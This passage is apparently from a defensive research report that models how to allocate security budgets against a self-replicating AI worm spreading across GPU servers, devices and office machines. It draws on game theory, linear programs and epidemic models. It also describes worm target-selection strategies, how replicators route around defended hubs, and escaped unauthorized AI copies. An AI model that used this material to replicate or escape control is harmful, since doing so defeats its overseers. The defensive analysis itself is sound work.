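Security games also usually give each target a fixed value, but a host's value depends on where its copies can go next. If the defender in the GPU-and-device example cut the number of server copies that a device copy can make from 0.5 to 0.1, the growth rate of the loop between servers and devices would fall from 1.41 to 0.63. The replicator would then grow fastest by staying on servers, at a rate of only 0.8. By protecting servers from devices, the defender would make devices unattractive without spending anything on the devices.

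Bier finds that as the number of equally valuable targets grows, a defender who must weigh the cost of protecting them should eventually protect none, because the attacker is so unlikely to choose any particular one. This conclusion depends on there being only one attack. A replicator can attack a million similar devices in turn, so a large number of targets increases the danger, although a software update can sometimes protect all of them at once.

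Deck, Foster and Song (2012), in *Alliances in Defense against an Opportunistic Opponent*, analyze an attacker who sees two defenses and strikes the weaker one. Defenders who act alone enter an arms race that consumes much of the value they are protecting, and both do better in an alliance. Lou and Vorobeychik, in *Equilibrium Analysis of Multi Defender Security Games*, similarly find that defenders often have reason to overprotect their own targets. A cloud company that overprotected its servers could push copies toward households. But running fewer copies on its servers would also protect others, and the company has little reason to pay for that benefit. Separate defenders could therefore spend too much or too little against a replicator, depending on which effect is larger.

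Some models of terrorism include an enemy that can build up strength. Keohane and Zeckhauser (2003), in *The Ecology of Terror Defense*, treat terrorist capacity as a stock, using a model first designed for accumulating pollutants. Hausken and Zhuang (2011) let a government choose between defending a target and attacking the terrorists' resources. When those resources are low, the government's best strategy is to attack them until the terrorists are deterred, without defending the target. Against a replicator, the corresponding strategy is to delete copies while they are few. If the defender deletes 90 percent of the copies in a large outbreak with a ρ of 1.2, the population takes about 13 generations to recover. Deleting copies once does not change ρ, but the delay is useful if the defender uses it to protect the neglected host type.

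## Equal spending, equal residual spread and concentration

A defender with several host types could spend the same amount on each, put the whole budget into one, or spend unequally so that every type has the same residual spread, meaning that a replicator would gain the same number of new copies from attacking any of them. These plans are easiest to compare when the number of new copies depends only on the target. The replicator then does best by attacking only the type with the highest residual spread, so the defender wants to make that maximum as low as possible. The best plan can differ when the number also depends on the parent.

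### The minimax rule

Let R_j be the yield of type j before any defense. Spending d_j reduces it to R_j · exp(−k_j d_j), so lowering type j to some level r costs

d_j = (1/k_j) · ln(R_j / r)

if R_j is above r, and nothing if R_j is already at r or below. The minimax allocation sets r so that these costs use up the budget exactly:

Σ (1/k_j) · ln(R_j / r) = B, summing over the types with R_j above r

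Only one value of r satisfies this equation, because the total cost rises steadily as r falls. Holding every type below r would cost more than B, so no affordable plan can do better. This derivation is for the replicator problem, but Powell's allocation of defenses among sites that terrorists might attack is similar.

Every type that receives money ends with the same residual spread, r. A type whose undefended yield is at or below r receives nothing, so a plan that equalizes residual spread can leave some types unprotected.

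The replicator can guarantee itself the same growth rate by dividing its effort among the funded types in proportion to 1/k_j, or equally if defense is equally effective everywhere. No allocation of the budget can then push ρ below r. The growth rate here is therefore the same whether the defender or the replicator commits first.

### Three host types and two units of budget

Suppose three host types have undefended yields of 3, 2 and 1.2. The defender has two units of budget, and k_j = 1 for every type. Copies currently put 80 percent of their effort into type 1, 15 percent into type 2 and 5 percent into type 3.

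The defender can find the minimax allocation by always spending on the types with the highest yield, as ORIGAMI does with guard coverage. Lowering type 1's yield from 3 to 2 takes ln 1.5, or 0.41. Lowering the yields of types 1 and 2 together from 2 to 1.2 takes another 1.02. Dividing the remaining 0.57 equally among all three types lowers each yield to 0.99.

| Plan | Spending on types 1, 2 and 3 | Residual spread on types 1, 2 and 3 | ρ with current effort | ρ after switching |
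|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 0, 0, 0 | 3, 2, 1.2 | 2.76 | 3.00 |
| All on type 1 | 2, 0, 0 | 0.41, 2, 1.2 | 0.68 | 2.00 |
| Equal spending | 0.67, 0.67, 0.67 | 1.54, 1.03, 0.62 | 1.42 | 1.54 |
| In proportion to yield | 0.97, 0.65, 0.39 | 1.14, 1.05, 0.81 | 1.11 | 1.14 |
| Minimax | 1.11, 0.70, 0.19 | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

If the copies never changed their targets, the best plan would be to spend the whole budget on type 1. Type 1 would still account for slightly more new copies than type 2, so no other type would be a better use of the money. But under that plan, copies that switched to type 2 would double in number every generation.

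Equal spending fails because the types need different amounts of protection. It spends 0.67 on type 3, which needs only 0.19, and leaves type 1 with a residual spread of 1.54. Bringing every type down to 1 with equal spending would require a budget of 3.30, 67 percent more than the minimax rule's 1.97.

Spending in proportion to yield comes closer but still lets the number of copies grow. Golany and colleagues note that proportional allocation is common in practice, although it isn't the best plan against either chance or an adversary.

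Records of past spread can make concentrating defenses look more effective than it is. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, 53 percent of infected agents never infected another, while the most prolific 20 percent caused 69 percent of transmissions. This is partly because some agents were infected too late to pass the infection on, but among those infected early enough, the top 20 percent still caused 62 percent. Screening what the most widely read agents share could prevent a disproportionate number of infections if the infection keeps spreading the same way.

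*GTI-mSEMP Framework* (2026) simulates malware in a layered sensor network. Concentrating defenses on the core gateways left the intermediate and outer layers vulnerable. When the simulated defender adjusted the budget in response to the malware, the allocation settled with a larger share for the gateways than for the outer devices. This weakly supports spending unequally without abandoning any layer, because the chosen parameters favored the defender.

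### Chen and Ji's worm-scanning game

The closest precedent for the minimax rule comes from research on internet worms. Chen and Ji's *Optimal worm-scanning method using vulnerable-host distributions* studies worms that find new machines by probing internet addresses. Most worms of the time probed at random. About 360,000 machines were vulnerable to the Code Red worm, so only one random probe in 12,000 would find one. But vulnerable machines cluster in certain networks, and a worm given their distribution could probe those networks more often.

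Suppose there are N vulnerable machines, and network i has Ω_i addresses and a share p_i of those machines. Each infected machine sends s probes per unit of time, and a share q_i of them goes to random addresses in network i. A probe in that network finds a vulnerable machine with probability N p_i / Ω_i, so each infected machine initially infects

α = sN · (p_1 q_1 / Ω_1 + p_2 q_2 / Ω_2 + … + p_m q_m / Ω_m)

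others per unit of time. The number of infected machines grows by a factor of 1 + α. The sum in parentheses is a weighted average of the densities p_i / Ω_i, with the worm choosing the weights. Its best response is to send every probe to the densest network, just as a replicator attacks the type with the highest residual spread.

The defender in this game chooses the shares p_i by deciding where to install the vulnerable program. Let J be the density of the densest network. Every p_i is then at most JΩ_i, and adding these inequalities gives 1 ≤ JΩ, where Ω is the total number of addresses. So J is at least 1/Ω, and it equals 1/Ω only if every network has the same density, which means p_i = Ω_i/Ω. The worm then gains nothing by choosing its targets, and α falls to sN/Ω, its value under random probing.

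To see how much choosing targets could matter, Chen and Ji simulated a worm based on Witty, which attacked firewall software in 2004. The simulation had 12,000 vulnerable machines, distributed across the internet like Witty's real victims. The worm started on 10 machines, and each infected machine sent 1,200 probes per second to find vulnerable ones.

| How the worm chooses addresses | Minutes to infect 90% of vulnerable machines |
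|---|---|
| At random from all addresses | 46.3 |
| At random from addresses in internet routing tables | 13.3 |
| In proportion to density across 256 large blocks | 6.6 |
| Always the densest remaining large block | 4.2 |
| In proportion to density across 65,536 smaller blocks | 1.6 |

Always probing the densest remaining block is unrealistic, because every copy would have to know which machines the others had already infected. Probing in proportion to density requires only a fixed table, which for the 256 large blocks would fit in 485 bytes and hardly slow the worm. This worm took at least six times as long when the vulnerable machines were spread uniformly across all addresses.

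More detailed knowledge makes the advantage much larger. In *An Information-Theoretic View of Network-Aware Malware Attacks*, Chen and Ji examined five sets of addresses, including those of web servers and Witty's victims, and found strong clustering in all of them. In a simulation based on one of these sets, a worm that probed only the densest of the smaller blocks had an early infection rate about 270 times that of a worm that probed at random.

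### Uniform density is not an equal number of machines

Uniform density means placing vulnerable machines in proportion to each network's number of addresses, not putting the same number in every network. Suppose a company has 100 of them to place in two networks, one with 1,000 addresses and the other with 9,000. If it puts 50 in each, the worm can succeed on 5 percent of its probes by targeting only the small network. If it puts 10 in the small network and 90 in the large one, the worm's success rate is 1 percent in either. Equal numbers fail here for much the same reason that equal spending fails in the three-type example.

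A defender who places software can only move vulnerable machines from one network to another, so the total never falls, and the best plan brings every network to the average density. A defender who buys protection can lower some yields without raising others, and can leave a type alone if its yield is already low enough. Infected machines in the worm game never recover, so α is always positive. Placing software uniformly can therefore slow the worm but not stop it, whereas enough protection can bring ρ below 1.

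Chen and Ji acknowledge that nobody controls where programs run across the whole internet, though an administrator could spread them evenly within one organization. Even that could be inconvenient, because networks often group similar machines to make them easier to manage.

A defender who cannot move the real machines may be able to add decoys. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2007), in *Misleading and Defeating Importance-Scanning Malware Propagation*, propose filling unused addresses with decoys that appear vulnerable. If a worm probes networks in proportion to their apparent density of vulnerable machines, and the decoys are in a network with few real targets, then adding U decoys to N vulnerable machines divides the worm's early infection rate by about (N + U)/N. With 12,000 vulnerable machines and 48,000 decoys, the worm would at first spread about five times more slowly.

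Decoys can also trap a worm's probes by holding its connections open. In simulations of a Witty-like worm, 12,000 such decoys were enough to stop the spread, provided defenders also hid 90 percent of the real vulnerable machines from the worm's initial survey. This plan draws the worm toward one network that appears dense, which is the opposite of making density uniform. Gu and colleagues expect that malware may eventually be able to escape such traps.

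### The argument for evenness

The argument for evenness is that a replicator will attack the type with the highest residual spread, so money spent lowering any other type is wasted. This reasoning leads to equal spending only if all the types also start with the same yield. As a general guide to defense, it rests on four assumptions:

- A unit of defense is equally effective on every host type.
- The defender can lower the yield of every type as far as necessary.
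- The growth rate of the copies is the only harm that matters.
- No host type runs out of machines.

### When defense works better on some types

When defense is more effective on some types than on others, equal spending no longer minimizes the largest residual spread, but equalizing residual spread still does. Suppose two types each have a yield of 2, and a unit of defense is four times as effective on one (k = 1) as on the other (k = 0.25). With a budget of two units, equal spending leaves residual spreads of 0.74 and 1.56. Under the minimax rule, 0.4 units go to the type that is easier to protect and 1.6 to the other, which leaves both at 1.34.

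The type that is harder to defend therefore gets four times as much money as the easier one, the reverse of what a defender would do to prevent the most infections per dollar. If the defender put everything into the easier type, the harder one would stay at 2 and copies would move there.

Finding a cheaper way to protect the hard type may be a better remedy. Doubling the effectiveness of defense on that type would lower r from 1.34 to 1.03. Without that improvement, the defender would need a budget two-thirds larger to achieve the same result.

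Even if every host type receives money, it may be best to spend it all on one kind of measure. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models a defender who divides a budget between detection and prevention to minimize the spectral radius of an attack. Once the attacker's capability passes a threshold, the defender does best by spending the whole budget on prevention. That threshold is lower when detection does more to increase the risk of extreme outcomes.

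### When a type stays above 1

The defender may be unable to protect some types, such as old devices whose manufacturer no longer issues updates. Suppose that in the three-type example, spending cannot lower the yield of type 2. The growth rate then cannot fall below 2. Spending 0.41 units on type 1 lowers its yield to 2, and spending the other 1.59 units does not slow growth further.

The minimax rule does not help the defender decide how to use that money. One option is a shared measure that cuts every yield, though it would have to cut each one by more than half to stop the outbreak. Disconnecting the type 2 machines from the network would also remove the obstacle. If neither is possible, the defender can still protect the most important machines while the number of copies grows elsewhere.

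A defense that sounds aggressive can still fall short. *AgentWorm* (2026) projects how an attack could spread among AI agents, assuming each infected agent reaches five others per cycle. The attack succeeds against 40 to 84 percent of targets, depending on the model, so each infected agent initially infects between 2 and 4.2 others per cycle. Cleaning half of the infected agents every cycle would still leave 37 to 58 percent of all agents infected in the long run, because cleaned agents can be reinfected. The projection's formula implies that defenders would have to clean 67 to 81 percent of infected agents per cycle to end the outbreak.

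Unprotected machines can also be scattered within every network. To analyze this case, Chen and Ji use a *non-uniformity factor*, which is how many times faster a worm initially spreads if it probes in proportion to the number of vulnerable machines in each block instead of at random. For blocks b = 1, 2, …, M of equal size, it is

M · (p_1² + p_2² + … + p_M²)

It equals 1 when every block has the same number of vulnerable machines and M when one block has them all. For the 65,536 smaller blocks, it ranged from 31 to 127 across the five data sets.

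Perfectly protecting a random share d of the machines multiplies the worm's early infection rate by 1 − d. If the non-uniformity factor is 50, defenders must protect 98 percent of machines to slow the worm to the speed of random probing. Imperfect protection on every machine would have the same effect if it blocked 98 percent of infection attempts. With only 95 percent of machines perfectly protected, the worm would still spread 2.5 times as fast as one that probes at random. Chen and Ji conclude that a partial rollout may achieve little. However, they compare the worm with a random one, which can itself spread quickly or slowly, so 98 percent is not a general threshold for containment.

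### Small outbreaks and repeated escapes

The minimax plan in the three-type example keeps ρ below 1, but only at 0.99, so an outbreak shrinks by just 1 percent per generation and lasts a long time. A single escaped copy would lead to an average of 116 copies, counting the first. If the replicator kept its current targets, putting all the money into type 1 would reduce that average to about 3.

New escapes make the problem worse. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) models an unauthorized population in which each copy makes an average of b others and F new copies escape in each generation. If b is below 1 and F stays constant, the population settles at F/(1 − b). With one escape per generation, an average of about 116 copies would therefore be running at any one time under the minimax plan, even though each line of copies would eventually die out.

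Cadotte also considers escapes from a growing authorized population. If a fixed fraction of its new copies escape, the expected number of unauthorized copies eventually grows as fast as the authorized population. Defending hosts reduces how many descendants each escaped copy leaves, but the defender also has to limit the number of escapes.

Near the threshold, a small budget increase greatly reduces the average outbreak. In the three-type example, increasing the budget from 2 units to 2.03 would roughly halve it. With 2.5 units, ρ would fall to 0.84, and a single escape would lead to an average of 6 copies. Small errors also matter, because if the defender had underestimated every yield by 1 percent, the minimax plan with 2 units would leave ρ slightly above 1. A defender should therefore aim well below the threshold instead of stopping at a calculated growth rate of 0.99.

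The number of copies may not be the only harm either. If type 3 were hospital computers, a defender might reasonably lower that type's yield below the yields of the other types, even though this would not reduce the replicator's best growth rate.

### When host types run out of machines

The minimax rule treats yields as constant, but each captured machine leaves one fewer to attack. *Sampling Strategies for Epidemic-Style Information Dissemination* (Vojnović, Gupta and colleagues, 2008) derives the best way for a worm to probe networks as their machines become infected. The worm starts with the network that has the highest density of uninfected machines and stays there until that density falls to the next highest. It then probes both networks, keeping their densities equal, and adds others in the same way. This evens out the networks from the top down, much as the minimax defender's spending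 does.

The advantage of choosing targets shrinks as the infection spreads. Suppose two networks of equal size have 900 and 100 vulnerable machines. The best strategy needs 32 percent fewer probes than random probing across both networks to infect 80 percent of these machines, but only 11 percent fewer to infect 99 percent. Vojnović and colleagues prove that random probing needs almost no more probes than the best strategy when the goal is to infect nearly every machine. Target choice therefore matters most early in an outbreak, when stopping the outbreak would also prevent the most infections.

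For any chosen final number of infections, Vojnović and colleagues find a fixed division of probes that uses no more probes than the best plan that changes over time. The worm must know the initial densities to use this division, but its copies do not have to report their progress to one another.

The minimax rule can waste money on a type with few machines. Suppose three types each have a yield of 2, defense is equally effective on all of them, and the budget is 1.6 units. Types 1 and 2 have millions of machines, but type 3 has only 500. The minimax rule divides the budget equally and lowers every type's yield to 1.17, so the copies can still spread through the large types.

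If the defender instead ignores type 3 and divides the money between the other two types, their residual spread falls to 0.90. Copies can double in number on type 3 at first, but they soon run out of machines there. An outbreak that starts with only a few copies will total fewer than 5,000 on average, even if it takes all 500 of those machines. This plan contains the outbreak and the minimax allocation does not, even though this plan's initial growth rate of 2 is much higher.

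For the plan to work, captured machines must not become available again. If defenders delete the copies on type 3 but do not fix the flaw, new copies can take the same machines repeatedly, and the supply of type 3 machines will not run out. The neglected type must also be small. If it had a million machines instead of 500, the same plan could allow nearly ten million copies.

The Witty worm shows how quickly a worm can spread through a small host type. CAIDA (2004), an internet research group, recorded the outbreak by monitoring a large block of unused addresses. Only about 12,000 computers were vulnerable, far fewer than for earlier widespread worms, and all of them ran security products from one company. The worm appeared the day after the flaw and its fix became public. It infected 110 machines in the first ten seconds and most of the vulnerable computers within 45 minutes. The fast start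 suggests that its creator had prepared a list of targets or already controlled some machines.

Defenders had no time to respond once the Witty worm appeared, so they have to decide before an outbreak whether to protect or neglect a type of machine like the one it infected. Witty could not move to other types after using up its hosts, but a replicator might. If 12,000 copies moved to large types with a residual spread of 1.2, they would be about 52 generations ahead of an outbreak that started there with a single copy. If the defender had reduced residual spread on the large types to 0.99, the 12,000 copies would still lead to a total of about 1.4 million copies on average. At 0.84, the total would be about 75,000.

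## When host types depend on one another

Equalizing residual spread works when host types are alternatives, because a replicator blocked from one type can move to another. But a replicator may need two types together, as in Guan and colleagues' worm, where small devices rely on GPU servers. Defending either type then slows the growth of copies on both.

### Defending either end of a loop

In the earlier example, a copy on a GPU server can make 4 copies on small devices or 0.8 on other servers. A copy on a device can make 0.5 copies on servers or 0.1 on other devices. The best loop runs from servers (G) to devices (D) and back, and the product of its yields after defense is

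2 · exp(−k_G d_G − k_D d_D)

Suppose k = 1 for both types. Any split with d_G + d_D = ln 2, or about 0.69 units, then brings the growth rate down to 1. The defender can put it all on servers, all on devices, or half on each. Every line of copies that follows the loop passes through both types equally often, so it doesn't matter at which step the defender stops them.

If defense is twice as effective on servers as on devices, all of it should go to servers, because 0.35 units there achieve as much as 0.69 on devices. When host types are alternatives, the type that is harder to defend gets more money, since copies would otherwise move to it. Here, copies could not sustain themselves on the undefended devices alone, because a copy that stays on devices makes only 0.1 others on average.

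It doesn't matter which of the two ends the defender spends on until another loop becomes the best one for the copies. If k = 1 and the defender spends only on devices, the growth rate falls to 0.8 after 1.14 units and then stops falling, because copies can grow just as fast by staying on servers. With 2 units, the defender can lower the growth rate to 0.52, but only by spending at least 0.43 units on servers.

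*An Algorithm for Linear Parametric Minimum Cycle Mean Problem* (Nishida, 2026) shows how to find every value of a single parameter at which the best loop changes. Defense on type j is such a parameter, since each unit lowers the logarithm of every yield into j by k_j. As long as the best loop has m types and includes j, each unit of defense on j lowers the logarithm of the growth rate by k_j/m. Once the best loop no longer includes j, more defense on j doesn't lower the growth rate any further.

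### A linear program for any number of types

With many host types, the defender has to hold down every loop at once. A *linear program*, which minimizes a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities, finds the best allocation:

minimize λ, subject to

ln a_ij − k_j d_j + u_j − u_i ≤ λ for every pair of types with a yield above zero

d_j ≥ 0 for every type, and d_1 + d_2 + … + d_n ≤ B

The minimax growth rate is exp(λ). The defender chooses the spending d_j, and the calculation also finds the numbers u_j, called *potentials*.

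A potential is the logarithm of a copy's long-run value w. In the GPU-and-device example, one step of the loop makes 4 copies and the other makes 0.5, but rescaling by these values gives 1.41 for both. The potentials thus spread a loop's growth evenly over its steps, so the defender can judge each step separately.

The potentials cancel around any cycle, as in the proof that the best growth rate is a cycle mean, so the smallest possible λ is the logarithm of the largest cycle mean. *Newton Steps are Faster for Linear Complementarity Problems* (2026) gives a similar way to construct potentials, based on a theorem Gallai published in 1958. The running time of this method grows with the cube of the number of types.

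Without defense, the program is classical. Krivulin (2013), in *Extremal Properties of Tropical Eigenvalues and Solutions to Tropical Optimization Problems*, credits Cuninghame-Green with reducing the problem of finding the potentials to a linear program. The version with defense was derived for the replicator problem and does not come from these papers. It stays linear because the logarithm of exp(−k_j d_j) is −k_j d_j. Each inequality contains a single yield because a best-responding copy needs only its best target, whereas the geometric program for fixed networks sums over all of a copy's targets.

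For 20 host types, the program has at most 400 inequalities for pairs of types, so the defender does not have to list every loop.

### The flow of copies

Every linear program has a *dual*, a second program with the same optimal value. Here the dual describes the replicator's side. Follow a line of copies through many generations, and let f_ij be the fraction of its steps that go from type i to type j. These fractions add up to 1, and the line arrives at each type as often as it leaves. Let F_j be the total flow into type j. The dual is

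maximize Σ f_ij ln a_ij − μB

subject to k_j F_j ≤ μ for every type j

Altschuler and Parrilo (2020), in *Approximating Min-Mean-Cycle for low-diameter graphs in near-optimal time and memory*, describe the version without a defender. They recall that any flow of this kind is a mixture of loops. At the optimum, only the loops with the largest mean, which Sergeev calls *critical*, carry flow.

The number μ is the rate at which the logarithm of the growth rate falls as the budget increases. Standard linear programming theory then gives the rule for where to spend. The effectiveness of defending type j, k_j, multiplied by the flow that type carries, F_j, equals μ for every type that receives money and is at most μ for every type that receives none.

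This rule replaces equal residual spread. If yields depend only on the target, all the potentials are equal and each inequality becomes ln R_j − k_j d_j ≤ λ, which is the earlier minimax rule. Otherwise, the best plan can leave very different residual spreads. The new rule is closer to the marginal rule for a fixed pattern of spread, which equalizes k_j times the share of a copy's ancestors that ran on type j. Under the new rule, however, the replicator chooses the ancestry.

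In the GPU-and-device example, half of all steps arrive at servers and half at devices. If defense is equally effective on both, each has a weighted flow of 0.5, so any split of the money between them is optimal until another loop catches up. If defense is twice as effective on servers, their weighted flow is 1 and the devices' is 0.5, so all the money should go to servers.

The flow also tells the replicator how to guarantee the same growth rate when it has to commit first. Suppose copies on type i divide their effort in proportion to the flows out of that type, so x_ij = f_ij / F_i. Each row of Kw = ρw then says that ρw_i is an average of the terms a_ij exp(−k_j d_j) w_j, with weights x_ij. An average is never smaller than the geometric mean with the same weights, so

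ln ρ + ln w_i ≥ Σ_j x_ij (ln a_ij − k_j d_j + ln w_j)

Multiplying by F_i and adding up the rows cancels the w terms, because arrivals equal departures. What remains is

ln ρ ≥ Σ f_ij ln a_ij − Σ k_j F_j d_j

The last sum cannot exceed μB, so no allocation of the budget can reduce ρ below exp(λ). As in security games with exactly opposed interests, the order of play does not affect the result. The argument holds only if copies are present on each separate loop that carries flow.

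### Three device types and one hub

Suppose that routers, cameras and TV boxes are three separate host types. Each forms a loop with GPU servers, but none can sustain copies without them:

| | GPU servers | Routers | Cameras | TV boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One copy on a GPU server | 0.8 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| One copy on any device | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The yields around each loop between servers and one device type multiply to 2, so without defenses, copies grow by a factor of 1.41 per generation. With k = 1 for every type, spending ln 2 on servers reduces the product for all three loops to 1. A defender who protects only the devices has to spend ln 2 on each type, or 3 ln 2 in total, because copies would otherwise spread through any loop whose product was still above 1. Splitting the spending between servers and devices does not help, since each unit taken from servers has to be replaced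 by one unit on each of the three device types.

The plans compare as follows when the budget is ln 2, or 0.69 units:

| Plan | Growth rate after the best response |
|---|---|
| Everything on servers | 1.00 |
| Equal spending on all four types | 1.19 |
| Equal spending on the three device types | 1.26 |
| Everything on one device type | 1.41 |

The defender should therefore spend the whole budget on servers, even though the replicator sees the defenses and chooses its best response. Half of all steps in the three loops lead to servers and the device types share the other half, so a unit spent on servers meets the most copies. Spending equally on all four types would require a budget of 2 ln 2 to bring the growth rate down to 1, twice as much as the best plan. Spending only on servers remains optimal until the growth rate falls to 0.1, when copies could do as well by staying on devices.

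A defender who equalized residual spread would prioritize the wrong types. The highest yield into each device type is 4, while the highest into servers is only 0.8, so the defender would start with the devices and ignore the servers. Bringing every yield in the table down to 1 this way would take 3 ln 4, or 4.16 units, six times as much as defending the servers.

Defending servers keeps its advantage even if copies don't have to choose among targets. If attacking took so little effort that each copy could produce its full yield on every type at once, ρ would be 3.01. Halving the spread to servers would lower ρ to 2.08, while halving the spread to all three device types would take three times the resources and lower it only to 2.24.

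However, spending on devices would be better if defense were more than three times as effective on them as on the hub. Defending a hub is valuable because many loops share it, but a large enough difference in effectiveness can outweigh that.

### Longer loops through the hub

A defender who checked only the loops between servers and a single device type could underestimate the threat. In the example, the loop from servers to routers to cameras and back has a product of 4 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.2. If the device types instead made 0.9 copies on one another, the product would be 1.8, and this loop would sustain growth too. Spending ln 2 on servers would still be enough, because it halves the product of every loop through them.

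Unequal yields can make longer loops much worse. Suppose a server copy can make 20 camera copies and a camera copy can make 0.1 server copies, so their loop still has a product of 2. If a camera copy can also make 0.9 router copies, and a router copy can make 0.5 server copies, the loop through all three has a product of 20 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 9. The growth rate is then 2.08, and containing the outbreak by defending servers alone takes ln 9, or 2.20 units. The linear program covers these longer loops automatically.

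In general, defending one hub can contain a best-responding replicator only if no loop that avoids the hub has a mean yield above 1. The hub then needs ln P / k_G of defense, where P is the largest product of yields around any loop through the hub.

### The same question in epidemiology

Epidemiologists use a similar test when they can treat or vaccinate only one group. The *type reproduction number* T counts the new infections in that group that one infected member eventually causes, either directly or through chains that pass through other groups and return. Kuniya (2021), in *Structure of epidemic models*, gives the formula for two groups. In the notation used here, it is

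T_G = K_GG + K_GD K_DG / (1 − K_DD)

Dividing by 1 − K_DD accounts for copies that spread among devices for several generations before one returns to a server. When the replicator follows the best loop in the GPU-and-device example, T_G is 4 × 0.5 = 2, so each server copy leads to two more server copies. The defender must cut spread to servers by more than 1 − 1/T_G, or half, to make the outbreak shrink. This agrees with the linear program, since spending ln 2 cuts that spread by exactly half.

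The formula applies only if K_DD is below 1. Kuniya notes that if the other group can sustain the infection by itself, no intervention restricted to the first group can control it.

Rabies vaccination campaigns in Tanzania, for example, focus on one host type, domestic dogs. *Potential for Rabies Control through Dog Vaccination in Wildlife-Abundant Communities of Tanzania* groups the other carnivores, including cats and many wild species, into a second type. The model can do this because the number of dogs that need vaccine depends on how many infections return to dogs from other animals, but not on which species they come from. Similarly, a defender who protects only servers needs to know how much spread returns to them, not which devices it came through.

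The number of hosts in each group affects the cost of defending it. *Individual and neighborhood based socioeconomic factors relevant for contact behaviour* compares targeted strategies by multiplying the share of a group that needs protection by that group's share of the population. In the replicator model, k_j corresponds to the population share. If the defender has to harden machines one by one, a unit of money has less effect on a type with many machines. On Guan and colleagues' network, five of the 33 machines were GPU hosts. If hardening any machine cost the same and worked equally well, a unit of money would have 5.6 times as much effect on the GPU type as on the other 28 machines as a group. The advantage could be smaller because GPU servers often have professional monitoring already, and the cheapest improvements may already have been made.

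A defender may also be able to protect a connection instead of a host type. *Approximating reproduction numbers* (2023) describes the *target reproduction number*, which extends the type reproduction number to chosen interactions between types. In the linear program, the defender would subtract the effect of such a measure from ln a_ij only for the pairs it covers. One login control that halved spread from every device type to servers would bring all three loops in the hub example down to 1. If each device type needed its own control, the defender would need three.

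### Adding a type that does not need the hub

We can add office machines powerful enough to run a model themselves. Each copy on an office machine can make 1.5 others on office machines, and all yields between office machines and the other types are 0.1. If a defender still puts the whole budget into servers, the copies on office machines multiply by 1.5 per generation, however large the budget.

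The best plan is to defend both servers and office machines and still give the devices no defense. Stopping growth takes ln 2 units for servers and ln 1.5 for office machines, a total of 1.10. Dividing defense equally among all five types would take 2.03 units, because every type would have to receive the 0.41 that office machines need.

If the budget remains 0.69 units, the defender can no longer reach a growth rate of 1:

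| Plan | Growth rate after the best response |
|---|---|
| 0.42 on servers, 0.27 on office machines | 1.14 |
| Equal spending on all five types | 1.31 |
| Everything on office machines | 1.41 |
| Everything on servers | 1.50 |

The flow explains the best split. Two-thirds of it circulates between servers and devices, and one-third stays on office machines. Servers receive half of the circulating flow, so servers and office machines each carry one-third of the total. However the replicator divides the rest among devices, each device type carries at most one-third, so the defender gains nothing by moving money to devices.

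At this optimum, the two kinds of loop have the same mean, but residual spread differs widely between host types. A server copy can still make 4 copies on each device type, while a device copy can make only 0.33 on servers and an office copy 1.14 on other office machines. The replicator can use either the server–device loops or the office loop, so the defender has to suppress both. Each server–device loop needs both servers and devices, so the defender only has to protect one of them.

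### Is there a bottleneck in practice?

Guan and colleagues' worm needs GPU machines, but not any particular one. If a GPU host becomes overloaded or unavailable, copies on other machines automatically send their queries to another GPU host. Surviving copies can also retake machines that defenders have cleaned. Shutting down one GPU host would therefore not contain the worm. The defender would have to make GPU hosts in general harder to take over, or clean them faster.

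The bottleneck may also lie outside the defender's network. At the start of each experiment, the worm used GPU machines elsewhere, which represented hosts it had already captured. Even if a company hardened all its own GPU servers, copies on its cameras and office computers could still send their queries to hijacked servers in other organizations. Blocking those connections would help, unless the copies found another route. An attacker who could pay for computing power might not need hijacked GPUs.

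Better small models could remove the bottleneck. Suppose that in the hub example, each copy on a device could make 1.2 copies on any device type without help from a server. Spending 0.69 units on servers alone would then leave a growth rate of 1.2. The cheapest plan that stops growth would cost 1.06 units, with 0.18 on each device type and 0.51 on servers. More than half of the money would go to devices, which previously needed none.

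## When the replicator can shift only part of its effort

A real replicator could fall somewhere between never changing its targets and redirecting all its effort at once. Its copies might have tools for only some kinds of machine, or might keep working through a list of targets that predates the defenses. The defender then faces a set of possible matrices K, one for each way the copies could react, and wants the plan that minimizes the largest ρ in that set. This is called *robust eigenvalue optimization*.

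Epidemiologists face this problem when they do not know contact rates exactly. *Data-Driven Allocation of Vaccines for Controlling Epidemic Outbreaks* (2014) allocates protection under uncertain rates of spread between districts, using a robust version of the geometric program for fixed networks. With a replicator, the uncertainty comes from an opponent rather than from incomplete data, but a defender who prepares for the worst case can treat both the same way. *The Competive Spectral Radius of Families of Nonexpansive Mappings* (2024) similarly notes that a second player can represent the uncertainty in a decision problem.

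### The mobility share

Let the *mobility share*, m, be the fraction of each copy's effort that can move. The remaining 1 − m follows the old pattern whatever the defender does. In the worst case, all the movable effort goes to the best target.

In the earlier example with three host types, copies put 80 percent of their effort into type 1. Spending both units of defense there leaves ρ at 0.68 if the copies keep their targets and 2.0 if they all switch to type 2. For a replicator between the two extremes,

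ρ = (1 − m) · 0.68 + m · 2.0

ρ passes 1 when m is about 0.24, so the plan fails if the copies can move a quarter of their effort. The minimax plan keeps ρ at 0.99 for every m, because all three types are equally good targets and the copies gain nothing by moving effort.

The best plan changes gradually with m:

| Mobility share m | Best spending on types 1, 2 and 3 | ρ under the best plan | ρ with everything on type 1 | ρ under the minimax plan |
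|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 0, 0 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 1.76, 0.24, 0 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| 0.3 | 1.49, 0.51, 0 | 0.91 | 1.08 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 1.30, 0.61, 0.10 | 0.98 | 1.34 | 0.99 |
| 0.58 or more | 1.11, 0.70, 0.19 | 0.99 | 1.45 to 2.00 | 0.99 |

Putting everything on type 1 stops being the best plan once m exceeds about 0.012, but the minimax plan does not become the best until m reaches 0.58. To hold the defender to 0.99, the replicator must divide its total effort equally among the three types. It cannot do this while its fixed effort on type 1, 0.8 · (1 − m), exceeds one-third. While m is below 0.58, the defender therefore gains by protecting type 1 more heavily than the minimax plan does.

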